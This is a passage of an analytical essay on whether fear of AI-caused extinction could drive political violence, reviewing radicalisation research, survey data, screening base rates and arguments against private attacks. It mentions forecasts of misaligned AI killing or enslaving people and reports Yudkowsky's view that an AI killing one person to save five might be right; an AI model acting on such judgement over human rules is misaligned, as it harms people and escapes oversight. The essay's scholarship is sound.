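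Critics have a stronger point about deadlines. *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, has an ending in which AI kills almost everyone in 2030. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) noted drily in November that 2027 was about six weeks away. But according to a clarification reproduced in Palladium, 2027 was the forecasters' single most likely year for human-level AI to arrive, not for extinction, and their median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2032. Other forecasts of catastrophe have nearer dates. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who saw perhaps a 20% chance that misaligned AI would end normal life within a year, through death, enslavement or collateral damage.

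Defenders reply that these forecasts are probabilities. According to Pinker, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, puts the chance of extinction from AI between one in five and one in three, so he thinks humanity will probably survive. Prophets do not usually describe their own predictions as unlikely. Defenders also cite experiments, revise their forecasts as new models appear, and hope people will act on them and prevent the catastrophe.

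Critics answer that such caution also protects forecasters from ever being shown wrong and, as Landau-Taylor argues, that the caveats get dropped as the story spreads. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* similarly criticizes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, for offering parables and no theory that data could refute. The demand for testable claims is fair, and forecasters can partly meet it. Although nobody can check a prediction of extinction in time to use the result, forecasters can predict a date when AI will be able to do a researcher's job, which anyone can check.

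The charge that believers see themselves as a chosen few also has some basis. In a discussion of *The AI Messiah*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, one defender argued that people shouldn't abandon their reasoning just because others with superficially similar beliefs disagree, but conceded that effective altruists, like religious fundamentalists, are ready to trust their own conclusions over other people's. Whether that readiness is useful or dangerous depends on whether the conclusions are right.

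These resemblances don't settle whether AI is dangerous. At a debate covered in The Korea Daily's *AI Doomsday* (2026), Beth Singler, who studies digital religion at the University of Zurich, compared the singularity, a predicted rapid rise in machine intelligence, with the Rapture, in which God takes the chosen up to heaven. Stephen Croft, a former Bishop of Oxford, replied that religious language is no reason to dismiss the risks. Thelot does dismiss them, concluding that the warnings matter less for policy than as a sign of ancient anxieties, but that doesn't follow. The many failed prophecies are a reason to demand good evidence, but the list is biased because nobody would survive to add a correct prediction of extinction.

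People who are nearly certain that AI will soon kill everyone hold an apocalyptic belief, however good their arguments are. The term doesn't fit people who put the chance at 5%, even if they think that risk is intolerable and devote their lives to reducing it.

### Which conditions apply to people who fear AI

Many of them have a deadline, though it is a range of dates rather than a single day. The stakes are total for all of them, since extinction would leave nobody to recover.

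People who fear AI catastrophe can identify a specific enemy more easily than people with earlier secular fears could. Billions of people share responsibility for climate change, and governments controlled the nuclear weapons, but a handful of companies with famous chief executives build the most advanced AI. Lubrano cites research suggesting that when people cannot tell who is to blame for harm done through AI, they turn their anger from algorithms to visible individuals and buildings. The argument for extinction risk doesn't require anyone to be evil, but a frightened person can easily come to see someone as a villain.

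The AI safety community mostly lacks isolation and a single authority. Many of its members have ordinary jobs, some of them inside AI labs. They argue in public about whether the risk is 5% or 90%, and nobody can give them all orders. Small groups at the edge can be very different, as the Zizians were. Wessinger and Lifton studied groups, so their theories also fit lone actors badly. Daniel Moreno-Gama, accused of attacking Sam Altman's home, is not known to have had a guru or lived in a closed community.

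People who fear AI catastrophe think the outcome depends on what humans do, and in this respect they are more like Wessinger's avertive groups than the Millerites. Nearly all of them act peacefully, and unlike Asahara, they do not want to hasten the end. But their belief does not itself rule out using violence to prevent catastrophe.

People who fear AI catastrophe have faced fairly little outside pressure, but governments could easily increase it. Wessinger notes that millennial believers who think they are being persecuted tend to expect catastrophe more strongly. Police could have the same effect on people who fear AI if they treated peaceful campaigners as suspects.

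## How people move from belief to violence

Research on apocalyptic groups is of little help in understanding people who act alone. Psychologists and criminologists have studied why one person turns to violence for a cause when thousands of others who share it do not. Three of their models have been especially influential. These were developed mostly with jihadists, nationalists and revolutionaries in mind, so applying them to fear of AI involves some guesswork.

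### Separate pyramids of opinion and action

The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko argue that radical opinion and radical action need separate explanations. In *Understanding Political Radicalization* (2017), they describe a pyramid for each, with most people at the bottom and very few at the top.

People who don't care about the cause form the base of the opinion pyramid. Above them are sympathisers, who believe in the cause but don't think it justifies violence. Next come people who think it does, and at the top are those who feel a personal moral duty to commit violence. The action pyramid starts with people who do nothing. Above them are activists who stay within the law, then "radicals" who break it, and finally terrorists, who attack civilians.

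People can skip levels, move back down, and be at very different levels of the two pyramids. Someone may believe for 40 years that violence is justified and never act on that belief. Another person may join an armed group out of love for a friend, or for excitement or status, and adopt its ideas later.

A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 90% and lobbies for a treaty is a sympathiser on the opinion pyramid and an activist on the action pyramid. Raising the estimate to 99% would not move the researcher up either one. To move up the opinion pyramid, the researcher would have to decide first that violence is acceptable and then that they must commit it themselves. The document that police allegedly found on Daniel Moreno-Gama referred to leading by example, which suggests he was at the top level of that pyramid. The action pyramid is cruder, since its third level includes both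 blocking a doorway and burning down an empty building.

Surveys support distinguishing opinion from action. In *Party affiliation, political ideology, views on democracy and society*, Pear reports on 8,620 US adults surveyed in 2022. Between 35% and 50% of Republicans, depending on the subgroup, thought violence was usually or always justified for at least one of 17 political objectives, compared with 25% to 27% of Democrats. The paper cautions that this gap depends on which objectives the researchers listed. Fewer than 3% of respondents were very or completely willing to threaten, injure or kill someone themselves, and the parties did not differ significantly on this.

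In *Toward a Profile of Lone Wolf Terrorists* (2014), McCauley and Moskalenko also tried to explain which people with radical opinions go on to attack alone, and suggested two types. The "disconnected-disordered" attacker has a grievance, few social ties and often a mental disorder. The "caring-compelled" attacker feels other people's suffering unusually strongly and concludes that someone has to act. Their example of this second type is Vera Zasulich, who shot the governor of St Petersburg in 1878 because he had ordered the flogging of a prisoner she did not know. Fear of extinction could plausibly motivate such a person, because the potential victims include everyone. However, the evidence for this type comes from only a handful of cases.

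### Moghaddam's staircase

Fathali Moghaddam, a psychologist at Georgetown University, compared radicalisation to climbing a building in which the staircase narrows towards the top. In *The Staircase to Terrorism* (2005) he described a ground floor and five floors above it:

- **Ground floor:** People judge whether society treats them fairly. Perceived injustice matters more here than actual poverty.
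- **First floor:** Those who feel wronged look for a remedy. Most go no further if they can improve their own position or have a say in decisions.
- **Second floor:** Those who find no remedy direct their anger at an enemy.
- **Third floor:** Some adopt a morality in which violence against that enemy is right, often while keeping this side of their lives secret.
- **Fourth floor:** They join a terrorist organisation, usually in a small cell, and divide the world rigidly into "us" and "them".
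- **Fifth floor:** The organisation prepares them to overcome the ordinary reluctance to kill.

The article *Beyond Misuse* extends this kind of thinking to AI. It argues that AI is creating conditions historically associated with the onset of political violence, partly by reordering labour markets. Those are ground-floor grievances, but people can fear extinction without having them. A well-paid engineer, for example, may feel that society has treated him fairly and still expect AI to kill him.

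The first floor is more relevant to extinction-risk belief because it concerns whether people think lawful remedies can work. *Life events and change in support for political violence* provides some evidence from a University of California, Davis, survey, in which people who agreed that "I gave up on politics" were more likely than others to have increased their support for political violence. Few of the life events in the survey were associated with such changes across the whole population, and a person might give up on politics because they already favour violence. Still, the result fits the history of Kaczynski and the European anarchists, who had all given up on reform.

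In 2011, Lygre and colleagues reviewed the evidence for Moghaddam's staircase. They found support for many of the psychological processes he placed on particular floors, but not for his claim that people move from one floor to the next in order. The top two floors also fit lone actors poorly, since they have no organisation to recruit or train them.

### Needs, narratives and networks

Arie Kruglanski, a psychologist at the University of Maryland, and his colleagues start from a need that nearly everyone has, the need to matter. In their account, violence becomes likely when three things come together:

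1. **A need.** Something awakens a person's desire for significance. It may be a humiliation, the threat of one, or a chance to become a hero.
2. **A narrative.** An ideology tells the person that violence for a cause is a way to gain significance.
3. **A network.** Other people confirm the narrative and give respect to those who act on it.

Jasko, LaFree and Kruglanski tested parts of the model in *Quest for Significance and Violent Extremism* (2017), using a database of 1,496 people who had radicalised in the United States, only some of whom had used violence. Those who had experienced failures at work or in their relationships were more likely to be violent, and so were those with radicalised friends. Including non-violent extremists makes the study more useful than one of violent people alone, because it helps to show how the two groups differ. However, the researchers relied on public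 records, which usually contain more about the private lives of people who commit murder than of those who commit minor offences such as trespassing.

The narrative about AI offers people a great deal of significance, since nobody could matter more than the person who saved humanity. But the same narrative can lead someone into safety research, and most people who want to help do that or something similar. It completes Kruglanski's second step only if it also presents violence as a way to help. PauseAI and Stop AI both refuse to honour violence, so they don't provide the third step, a group that rewards violence with respect.

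A lone actor may find approval from a large audience that admires attackers, and that audience may work as a network even if its members don't know each other. Paula Granger's review of research, described in HSToday's *CTEC Releases Paper on How the Internet Fuels Lone Actor Political Violence*, examines how online spaces make it easier for people to act without a leader. Moreno-Gama had noticed how many people excused what Luigi Mangione allegedly did.

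### Risk factors for radical opinions and for violence

Michael Wolfowicz and colleagues have done the most thorough work on which characteristics are associated with radicalisation. Their 2021 review, *Cognitive and Behavioral Radicalization*, pooled results from 127 studies in democratic countries. It analysed radical attitudes, intentions and behaviour separately, because a factor that strongly predicts one may only weakly predict another.

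Age, sex, education and other demographic characteristics were generally only weakly related to radicalisation. Psychological traits and factors familiar from ordinary criminology, such as low self-control and delinquent friends, tended to be more strongly related to it, but most of the correlations were still modest. A correlation of 0.2, for example, means that a factor accounts for only 4% of the variation in radicalisation between people.

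Extremist violence has a lot in common with ordinary crime. *Correlates of Violent Political Extremism in the United States* (LaFree et al., 2018) compared violent with non-violent extremists and found that the violent ones were more likely to have a criminal record, a history of mental illness and radical friends, and to lack a stable job. None of these factors is a belief, so a moderator trying to tell which of two equally alarmed forum members is more dangerous would learn little from asking each how likely they think extinction is.

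Attitudes to violence itself are more informative, at least about who supports terrorism. *AI roots out three key predictors of terrorism support* (Dolan, 2025) describes an analysis of more than 90,000 people in 65 countries. People who justified terrorism also tended to treat other violence as normal, to be flexible about moral rules and to hold anti-democratic views. This suggests that support for terrorism is part of a wider outlook that a person could bring to almost any cause.

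These results may not apply everywhere. Hruschka and Sabic-El-Rayess, who compared support for terrorism across countries, note that most earlier research was done in Western settings. Almost nobody studied in that research was violent because of AI, so applying it here assumes that such people resemble other extremists.

### What lone actors told other people

Most lone actors tell someone that they intend violence before they attack, which researchers call leakage. *Bombing Alone* (Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert, 2014) covers 119 people who had carried out or planned terrorist attacks in the United States and Europe.

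| What the researchers found | Share of the 119 |
|---|---|
| Other people knew about the grievance | 82% |
| Other people knew about the commitment to an extremist ideology | 79% |
| The attacker told family or friends of an intention to engage in terrorism | 64% |
| People who knew the attacker described him or her as socially isolated | 53% |
| History of mental illness or personality disorder | 32% |

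The attackers were often only partly isolated. Nearly half had met members of a wider political movement face to face. The sample also included pairs and some people with links to an organisation, so "lone" is a loose description. Single-issue attackers, such as those motivated by abortion or animal rights, were more likely than the others to give specific warnings beforehand and to have a history of mental illness. They are probably the attackers in the study most similar to someone who attacks over AI.

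*Lone-Actor Terrorism* (2016), published by the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, found a lower rate of leakage, 46% among 120 perpetrators in Europe. The true share is uncertain because researchers define leakage differently and depend on what journalists and courts recorded. At either rate, friends and relatives have a real chance to prevent an attack.

The British study found that 35% of perpetrators reportedly had a mental disorder, compared with an estimated 27% of the general population. This difference is small, but the gap is much wider for some serious illnesses. In a later study of 153 lone actors, Corner, Gill and Mason (2016) found schizophrenia in 8.5%, compared with about 1% of the public. Corner and Gill (2015) estimated that the odds of having a mental illness were more than 13 times as high for lone actors as for members of terrorist groups. This may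 be partly because groups turn away recruits who seem unreliable.

Almost nobody with schizophrenia commits a terrorist attack, and two-thirds of the attackers Gill studied had no recorded mental disorder. Mental illness may help explain a particular attack, as Moreno-Gama's lawyer says it does in his client's case, but it is a very poor way to identify attackers in advance.

Like the research on violent apocalyptic groups, *Bombing Alone* has no peaceful comparison group, so it cannot show how many people speak of violence but never commit it. Online, that number must be very large.

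### Fear of technology and support for violence

None of this research included questions about technology, but a 2026 study in the journal *Terrorism and Political Violence* found a "robust association between technological fear and support for political violence" among US adults. The finding is quoted in *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), published by GNET, a research network on extremism and technology. GNET treats it as a reason to watch how anti-technology content spreads on social media.

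The finding matters because it links violence to fear of technology in the general public, not just in a few attackers. But "robust" usually means that an association holds up when researchers analyse the data in different ways, and such an association can still be very small. An association also doesn't establish that fear makes people favour violence. Distrust of governments and companies could produce both, or people who already favour violence may be quicker to see threats.

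Fear of technology is also much broader than the belief that AI could cause human extinction. In *AI, Social Media, and the Politics of Anti-technology*, Zilinsky and Zeitzoff developed a scale that separates three areas of anti-technology attitudes and tested it on two samples of Americans. A parent who thinks social media is ruining her children and a programmer who expects a superintelligence to kill everyone might both score as fearful. To study people like the programmer, researchers would have to ask separately about extinction. They would also have to ask people whether they would use violence themselves, as well as whether they support it.

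### Support for violence fell by mid-2026

The UC Davis researchers have surveyed Americans about political violence since 2022, questioning many of the same people repeatedly. If growing fear of AI were making the public more violent, their results might show some sign of it. So far the trend has mostly been flat or downward.

Support for political violence and personal willingness to commit it do not always move in the same direction. Support fell between 2022 and 2023, but slightly more people expected to shoot someone in a situation where they thought political violence was justified. *Trends in views of democracy and society and support for political violence* reports little or no change the following year. Between mid-2024 and mid-2025, the share who thought violence was usually or always justified for at least one of 20 objectives rose from 32.3% to 35.6%, according to UC Davis Health's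 *Survey shows little shift in Americans’ views on political violence*. Personal willingness to commit violence did not rise over that period, and willingness to kill fell slightly.

Support for political violence then dropped. *Good News on Political Violence* (Kleinfeld, 2026) reports that 51 of the survey's 53 indicators had fallen by mid-2026 among more than 7,500 people whom researchers surveyed repeatedly. *Support for political violence drops across the board* (Dolan, 2026) reports that willingness to do physical harm declined across the political spectrum.

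The overall decline in support for political violence is real, but it did not extend to every group on every question. Knighton (2026), in *Study Finds Support for Political Violence Declining*, an article on a gun-rights site, quotes the UC Davis preprint at length. Agreement fell with all three statements about a possible need for political violence, but only one decline was statistically significant. More people than before expected a civil war within a few years. Republicans who identified with the MAGA movement agreed more strongly with all three statements, and one of those increases was significant.

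Kleinfeld, who studies political violence, considers several explanations, including that people have redirected their anger from politicians to other targets, such as data centres. She sees a little evidence for this but doubts it explains much. She also notes that recorded threats against local officials had fallen to their lowest level since the Bridging Divides Initiative began counting them, though the group asked her to treat its numbers with caution.

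The survey's timing limits what it can show about AI. It took place in mid-2026, after the attack on Sam Altman's home but before September, when Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic brought fears of extinction to a far larger audience. The 2027 survey will be a better test because more people will have encountered those fears.

The percentages are also hard to take literally, because some respondents click carelessly and others are boasting or imagining a war. In the 2025 survey, about 1.5% of both strong Democrats and MAGA Republicans said they were very or completely willing to kill someone for a political objective. Among all American adults, that rate would amount to about 4 million people.

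The wording of survey questions matters just as much. Maese and Ritter found in *Youth, Loneliness and Political Violence in the U.S.* that only 16% of Americans thought violence was "sometimes OK" to achieve a political goal. Age was the strongest predictor, with adults under 30 the most likely to hold this view. People who felt socially isolated were also more accepting of violence. *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* (2025), from Ohio State's IDEA, describes how Ryan Kennedy used AI to ask follow-up questions and found far less support than ordinary polls had suggested. The UC Davis questionnaire avoids some of the confusion by defining violence as physical force strong enough to cause pain or injury.

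Almost no one approves of killing political opponents, but many more people would publish an opponent's private details, according to Good Authority's *Very few Americans support actual political violence. Many more support intimidation* (2025). The second finding may be more relevant to AI companies, because publishing such details was central to the campaign against Huntingdon Life Sciences.

### Why screening believers would fail

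Suppose, using invented numbers, that one million people fear extinction from AI and ten of them would attack someone. A police force or an online platform screens all of them with a test that catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. This test would be far more accurate than any existing method of predicting political violence.

The test catches nine of the ten attackers. It also flags 1% of the other 999,990 people, or about 10,000. Only nine of the roughly 10,009 people flagged are dangerous, so investigators who treated them all as threats would be wrong about more than 99.9% of them.

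Even a better test that wrongly flagged only one harmless person in 1,000 would list about 1,000 harmless people and nine attackers for every million people screened. The assumed rate of ten attackers per million is also probably much too high. At that rate, the roughly 100 million American adults who are very concerned about AI threatening human survival would include 1,000 attackers. There has been only one recent case with a clear extinction motive, a far smaller number even allowing for those whose concern falls short of believing in extinction risk. Concern about extinction is too common to be a useful warning sign. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology’s effect* found that 41% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that a technology would end the human race.

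Starting with a smaller group makes a much bigger difference. If friends reported 1,000 people for saying they intended to attack someone, and ten of them really would, the original test would flag nine attackers and about ten harmless people. Nearly half of those flagged would be dangerous. The improvement comes entirely from starting with people who have disclosed an intention to commit violence instead of people who share a belief. Nobody knows what proportion of people who disclose such an intention go on to attack, and friends can report what they hear only if they recognise it as serious and know whom to tell.

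## Whether a high risk of extinction could justify private violence

A common taunt is that anyone who truly believed AI might kill everyone would already have turned to violence. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, collected examples after the April attack on Sam Altman's home. One person asked a campaigner why she didn't bomb a data centre if stopping AI mattered so much. Another wrote that people who believe in the risk but refuse to be violent are cowards. Mowshowitz considers the taunt a trap, because those who support violence are treated as dangerous people who must be stopped, and those who oppose it can be ignored as insincere.

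Eliezer Yudkowsky answered the same taunts in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), an essay published after the attack. He tells young readers who see themselves as humanity's defenders that the people goading them expect to benefit from violence, because it discredits everyone who fears AI. That is a good reason to distrust the advice. But some people who ask the question are just puzzled, and a frightened person might ask it sincerely.

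### The premises of the argument

To get from "AI will probably kill everyone" to "I should attack someone", a person needs at least six premises:

1. **Risk.** Advanced AI is likely to kill everyone unless someone stops it.
2. **Responsibility.** The intended victim is responsible for the danger in a way that makes it permissible to harm them.
3. **Effect.** The attack would lower the risk.
4. **Necessity.** Nothing less harmful would do so.
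5. **Proportion.** The attack would do much less harm than it prevented.
6. **Judgement.** The person can trust their own assessment of the other five.

The argument fails if any one of these claims is false, and the taunt includes only the first. Someone can therefore put the risk at 99% and still consistently reject violence.

Some critics say that if belief in extinction risk could justify violence, then the belief must be false, or at least nobody should voice it. Yudkowsky points out that a claim's truth doesn't depend on whether somebody could misuse it. He compares the fear of AI with the fear in 1945 that every country would get nuclear weapons and eventually use them. People who held that fear worked for a system of international controls. They didn't prove their sincerity by attacking the owners of uranium mines, which would have solved nothing.

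### Who counts as responsible

An accusation can be true without making the accused a legitimate target for violence. Scott Alexander makes this point about accusations of fascism on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He lists three claims that can't all be true: many Americans are fascists, fascists are acceptable targets for political violence, and political violence in America is currently unacceptable. He keeps the first because people must be free to make factual claims that might be true, and the third because the norm against violence holds back civil conflict, so he rejects the second. Someone who believes that AI executives are endangering everyone can likewise keep that belief and reject violence against them.

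A common view in the ethics of self-defence is that people lose some of their protection against harm if they are responsible for an unjust threat. A gunman firing into a crowd is the clearest case. An AI executive is a much less clear case, because thousands of researchers, investors, suppliers and officials contribute to the same danger, and many of them think their work makes the world safer. Mowshowitz believes that most people who say they aren't worried about extinction mean it. A sincere mistake doesn't remove all responsibility, but it is very different from intending to kill.

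Attacks also endanger people who bear almost no responsibility at all. One of the attempted murder charges against Daniel Moreno-Gama concerns a security guard.

### Whether an attack would lower the risk

Yudkowsky focuses mostly on the third premise. If the head of Google DeepMind tried to close the lab, he writes, the owners would replace him. If Google's founders shut down all its AI research, the researchers would go to other companies, and Nvidia would sell all its chips to someone else. Blocking one coal-fired power station keeps some carbon dioxide out of the air, but stopping one AI lab doesn't save a proportionate number of lives, because a superintelligence built anywhere could kill people everywhere. Desperation doesn't make violence effective, just as a parent's certainty that a child has terminal cancer doesn't make killing puppies a cure.

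Commenters on the essay objected that the comparison with puppies is too easy. An attacker probably thinks that a particular executive is speeding up the race and that removing him would gain time. Another commenter thought that the loss of Google's lab might give governments several extra months to legislate, if Google were ahead. This criticism is fair. Yudkowsky's claim that local efforts achieve nothing would also count against some lawful campaigns, and he doesn't need it, because an attack could gain a little time and still make extinction more likely.

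*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, lists ways that could happen. China's government would probably refuse to deal with a movement it associated with violence, which would make an agreement with the United States less likely. Frightened executives might speed up their work. Labs might cancel outside audits and treat internal critics as security threats, and governments might move decisions about AI into closed meetings of defence officials.

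These are all forecasts, and the post offers little evidence for them. One commenter noted that supporters of violence are unlikely to correct its mistakes publicly. The author replied that he had used two AI models to check it for errors, but had left out the strongest opposing argument because he feared someone would quote it out of context. The list is still useful because it shows how many separate things would have to go right for an attacker.

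Even an extreme pessimist has something to lose from violence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone puts humanity's chance of survival at 5%, with four percentage points coming from a possible international agreement and one from everything else. An attack that made an agreement a quarter less likely would lower the chance of survival by one point. The delay it caused would have to double all the other chances of survival to make up for that loss. Someone who puts the chance of survival at exactly zero has no reason to attack anyone, since on that estimate nothing can help.

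### Proportion and self-defence

The fifth premise is a weak restraint when the stakes are this large. But high stakes can't show that an act is worth doing, because they multiply its effect whether it is good or bad. About eight billion people are alive today, so cutting the risk of extinction by one in ten million would save 800 lives on average, and by that arithmetic almost any atrocity could look proportionate. Raising the risk by the same amount would cause 800 deaths on average, and nobody can tell in advance whether an attack would raise or lower the risk by so little.

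Most people would also find it hard to defend a total rejection of violence. The Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, observes that most people accept some version of a right to life and a right to self-defence, and that arguments for political violence are based on these rights. However, self-defence justifies violence only under strict conditions.

One condition is that the threat must be imminent. Extinction from AI depends on many further steps by many people. Even Buck Shlegeris's estimate of perhaps a 20% chance that AI will end normal life within a year leaves time to try something other than violence.

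Imminence alone can't settle the matter, though. A hostage whose captor plans to kill her next week may surely fight back today if today is her only chance. Her justification is that she has no other way out. Many people who fear superintelligence think it will be too late to act once the danger is obvious, so they could in good faith reject the requirement that a threat be imminent.

They would still have to show that the violence is necessary, which is harder. The hostage can stop the threat by escaping from one man, but injuring one executive leaves every lab running, and harm that doesn't stop a threat can't be necessary to stop it. If the third premise is false, so is the fourth.

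The ordinary moral rule against killing also applies. A strict version forbids murder even when it would produce a better result. Mowshowitz holds that political violence is ineffective and would be immoral even if it worked.

### Why people should distrust their own judgement

Yudkowsky defends the rule against murder on different grounds in his 2008 essay *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)*. He argues that evolution has shaped people to believe they are acting for the good of the group when they are gaining power for themselves. He compares the human mind to a computer running on "corrupted hardware". The feeling that a killing would benefit everyone is therefore poor evidence that it would. People need a rule to correct for this, which he states as "do not murder even for the good of the tribe".

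Philosophers often test such rules with an invented case in which murdering one person is certain to save five. Yudkowsky replies that no human being can ever have that certainty, though he thinks this reply is something of a dodge. He also says that the rule is meant for human beings and isn't a basic truth about right and wrong. He thinks a well-designed AI that killed one person to save five might be doing the right thing.

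In *Thinking seriously about violence*, Masley also thinks that evolution left people with bad intuitions about violence, and that violence doesn't turn anyone into "a player in the game of history". This warning is consistent with Arie Kruglanski's research on the need to matter, since a person who longs to be important has a motive to overestimate what one dramatic act would achieve.

### The unilateralist's curse

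Good motives and clear thinking don't remove the problem. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider an action that any member of a group can take alone and that affects everybody. Each member wants what is best for everyone, estimates the action's value with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If even one person overestimates the value badly enough, that person will act, however many others judge the action harmful.

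Suppose five people who fear extinction are considering the same drastic act. Its true value is −1, so it would do harm. They estimate its value at −2.1, −1.4, −1.1, −0.7 and +0.3. The average is exactly −1, so the group as a whole has judged correctly. But only the fifth person, whose estimate is furthest from the truth, thinks the act would do good, and that person carries it out.

According to the paper's formula, if each of N people has a probability p of mistaking a harmful act for a good one, the probability that at least one of them does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If their errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, p is about 16% for an act whose true value is −1. The chance that somebody acts is then about 50% in a group of four, 58% in a group of five and 82% in a group of ten.

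In a very large group, even a tiny individual error rate is enough for some people to wrongly decide that violence would help. If a million people fear extinction and each has a one-in-100,000 chance of making this mistake, about ten of them will make it.

Auctions have a similar problem, called the winner's curse. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, explains that the winning bidder may well have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. A sensible bidder allows for this by bidding lower. Bostrom and colleagues work out the equivalent adjustment for people who want to do good. If actions are as likely to be good as bad, the only person able to act can go ahead on any positive estimate. When two people could act, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and the threshold rises to 1 when four could.

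They also propose the simpler remedy of leaving the decision to a group or an institution, such as the law, while continuing to disagree with it. Their slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought". In 1974 American microbiologists did something like this when they suspended research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until scientists could meet and agree on safety guidelines.

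Critics reply that progress often depends on people who refuse to conform. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites Bostrom and colleagues' admission that history doesn't clearly support their principle. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with the same access would probably have disapproved. They suggest that people may remember successful rebels and forget the others, such as the landowner who released a few rabbits in Australia in 1859 and caused an agricultural disaster.

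Ellsberg's example does little to justify an attack in any case, because he gave the public information and let them decide what to do. An attacker decides for everyone and can't reverse a death.

The model's more important weakness here is that it assumes people make their mistakes independently. People who fear AI often read the same authors and may share the same errors, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than if each had judged independently. Still, someone drawn to violence should notice that people who are just as frightened, including some who put the risk of extinction above 90%, have considered the same argument and rejected it.

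The curse also applies to AI labs. If several companies could build a superintelligence, the one most optimistic about safety is likely to build it first. Obeying national laws wouldn't solve this, because the most optimistic country would permit what the others had banned. The curse therefore gives someone who fears extinction a reason to support binding international rules.

### The dispute over the *Time* article

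In *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, published in *Time* in 2023, Yudkowsky proposed an indefinite worldwide ban on training the most powerful AI systems, with no exception for governments or armies. If a country outside the agreement built a large computing cluster, he wrote, other states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also thought nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

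This was plainly a proposal for governments, though some opponents have treated it as a call for individuals to bomb data centres. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky explains why he thinks the difference matters. In a well-run country, the state's force is predictable and avoidable, and it comes from a few sources whose rules anyone can learn. People know that if they pay their taxes, nobody will shoot them. A private attacker offers no such rule, so the victims can't know what would keep them safe. Only governments could enforce a ban everywhere, and he thinks a ban that didn't apply everywhere would fail.

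The ethics of war has a similar requirement, legitimate authority, which reserves the decision to use force for a body entitled to make it. States don't always deserve that authority. One commenter on the essay pointed out that England's Parliament fought Charles I in the name of rules the king had broken. Another, who lives in Russia, wrote that some governments make laws so broad that everybody breaks them, which lets officials punish anyone they like. These examples show that a government can be lawless and that a body opposing it can have a better claim to authority, but they don't justify violence by a lone attacker, who represents and answers to nobody.

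The proposal to strike countries outside the treaty is harder to defend. In a discussion of the article on the Effective Altruism Forum, one critic said that attacking a country that never signed a treaty doesn't enforce it. A defender replied that a state that openly built biological weapons could also expect retaliation, even if it hadn't joined the ban on them, and that diplomacy and sanctions would come first. But the UN Charter generally permits force only in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval. Without that approval, a strike on a country that hadn't attacked anyone would probably be illegal, which is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's case for law.

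Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that the theorist wanted readers to fear a hypothetical danger more than the nuclear war his policy might cause. Others thought whether the policy was justified depended entirely on the risk of extinction. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the article wrote that at a 1% risk nearly everyone would call the plan deranged, but at 50% or more everyone would join the fight against the machines.

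That way of thinking makes the line between state and private force look unstable, because a probability high enough to justify risking nuclear war can seem to justify much smaller acts by individuals too. But the justification also depends on the other five premises, and several that might be true of a treaty are false of private violence. A treaty could apply everywhere, give people advance warning and have the support of many governments.

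A participant in the forum discussion argued that people who know their estimates of the risk are far higher than most experts' should be very cautious about taking extreme action themselves. The participant was less worried about such people recommending extreme action to governments, because officials will also hear from experts with more typical views. Someone can therefore think Yudkowsky's airstrike policy is reckless and still recognize that it does not permit individuals to use violence.

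### If violence seemed likely to work

Many of the arguments against violence are strategic, so they depend on facts that could change. Yudkowsky's point about replaceable developers, for example, would no longer apply if one company were years ahead of every rival and nobody could take its place. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* gives only strategic reasons, so someone who thought the situation had changed could set many of them aside.

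A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay said that people expect to hear that terrorism is wrong. A long explanation of why it wouldn't work makes them uneasy, according to the commenter, because they wonder what the speaker would do if it did work.

Mowshowitz thinks the complaint is unfair. He says people argue about whether violence works because almost everyone already agrees that it is immoral, and its effectiveness is less obvious. Leaving morality out therefore doesn't show that they would accept violence if it worked. This is a good defence of the speakers, but their arguments, like the Animal Liberation Front's tactical restraint, still rule out violence only as long as people judge that it won't work.

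According to the same commenter, when someone asked Yudkowsky whether terrorism would be worthwhile if it could stop AI, he said he hadn't claimed that and pointed to his 2008 essay. The rule in that essay holds up better than a purely strategic argument because it applies even when murder seems likely to help. A person who says "this time it really would work" is relying on judgement they should distrust under the rule. But the rule is based on human fallibility, so people who think they are free of ordinary human failings might think it doesn't apply to them.

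An absolute rule against murder doesn't depend on forecasts about AI companies and governments, which can change within months. It won't persuade anyone who already rejects absolute rules, but strategic arguments may persuade some of those people. The moral argument still has to be able to stand without the strategic ones, because they do depend on such forecasts.

### Whether violence could be a last resort in late 2026

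Violence is a last resort only if a person has tried the lawful alternatives or has good reason to think them hopeless. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay asked what people should do when the authorities refuse to act, given how much money technology companies can spend on politics. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* (2026) argued that people who believe in votes and laws are less likely to turn to violence, and criticised OpenAI's lobbying against regulation.

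People may also think they have no options because nobody has told them what they are. In September, Jacob Coxon posted his warning about extinction. Two days later, Forlini (2026) complained in Fortune that Coxon hadn't answered the most important question, which was what readers were supposed to do.

Yudkowsky says he told the supporters of a proposed national ban on new data centres that it wouldn't protect anyone from a superintelligence built abroad. They later added limits on exporting AI chips to countries without similar rules. He isn't sure he caused the change, but he was surprised by how sensible some politicians turned out to be.

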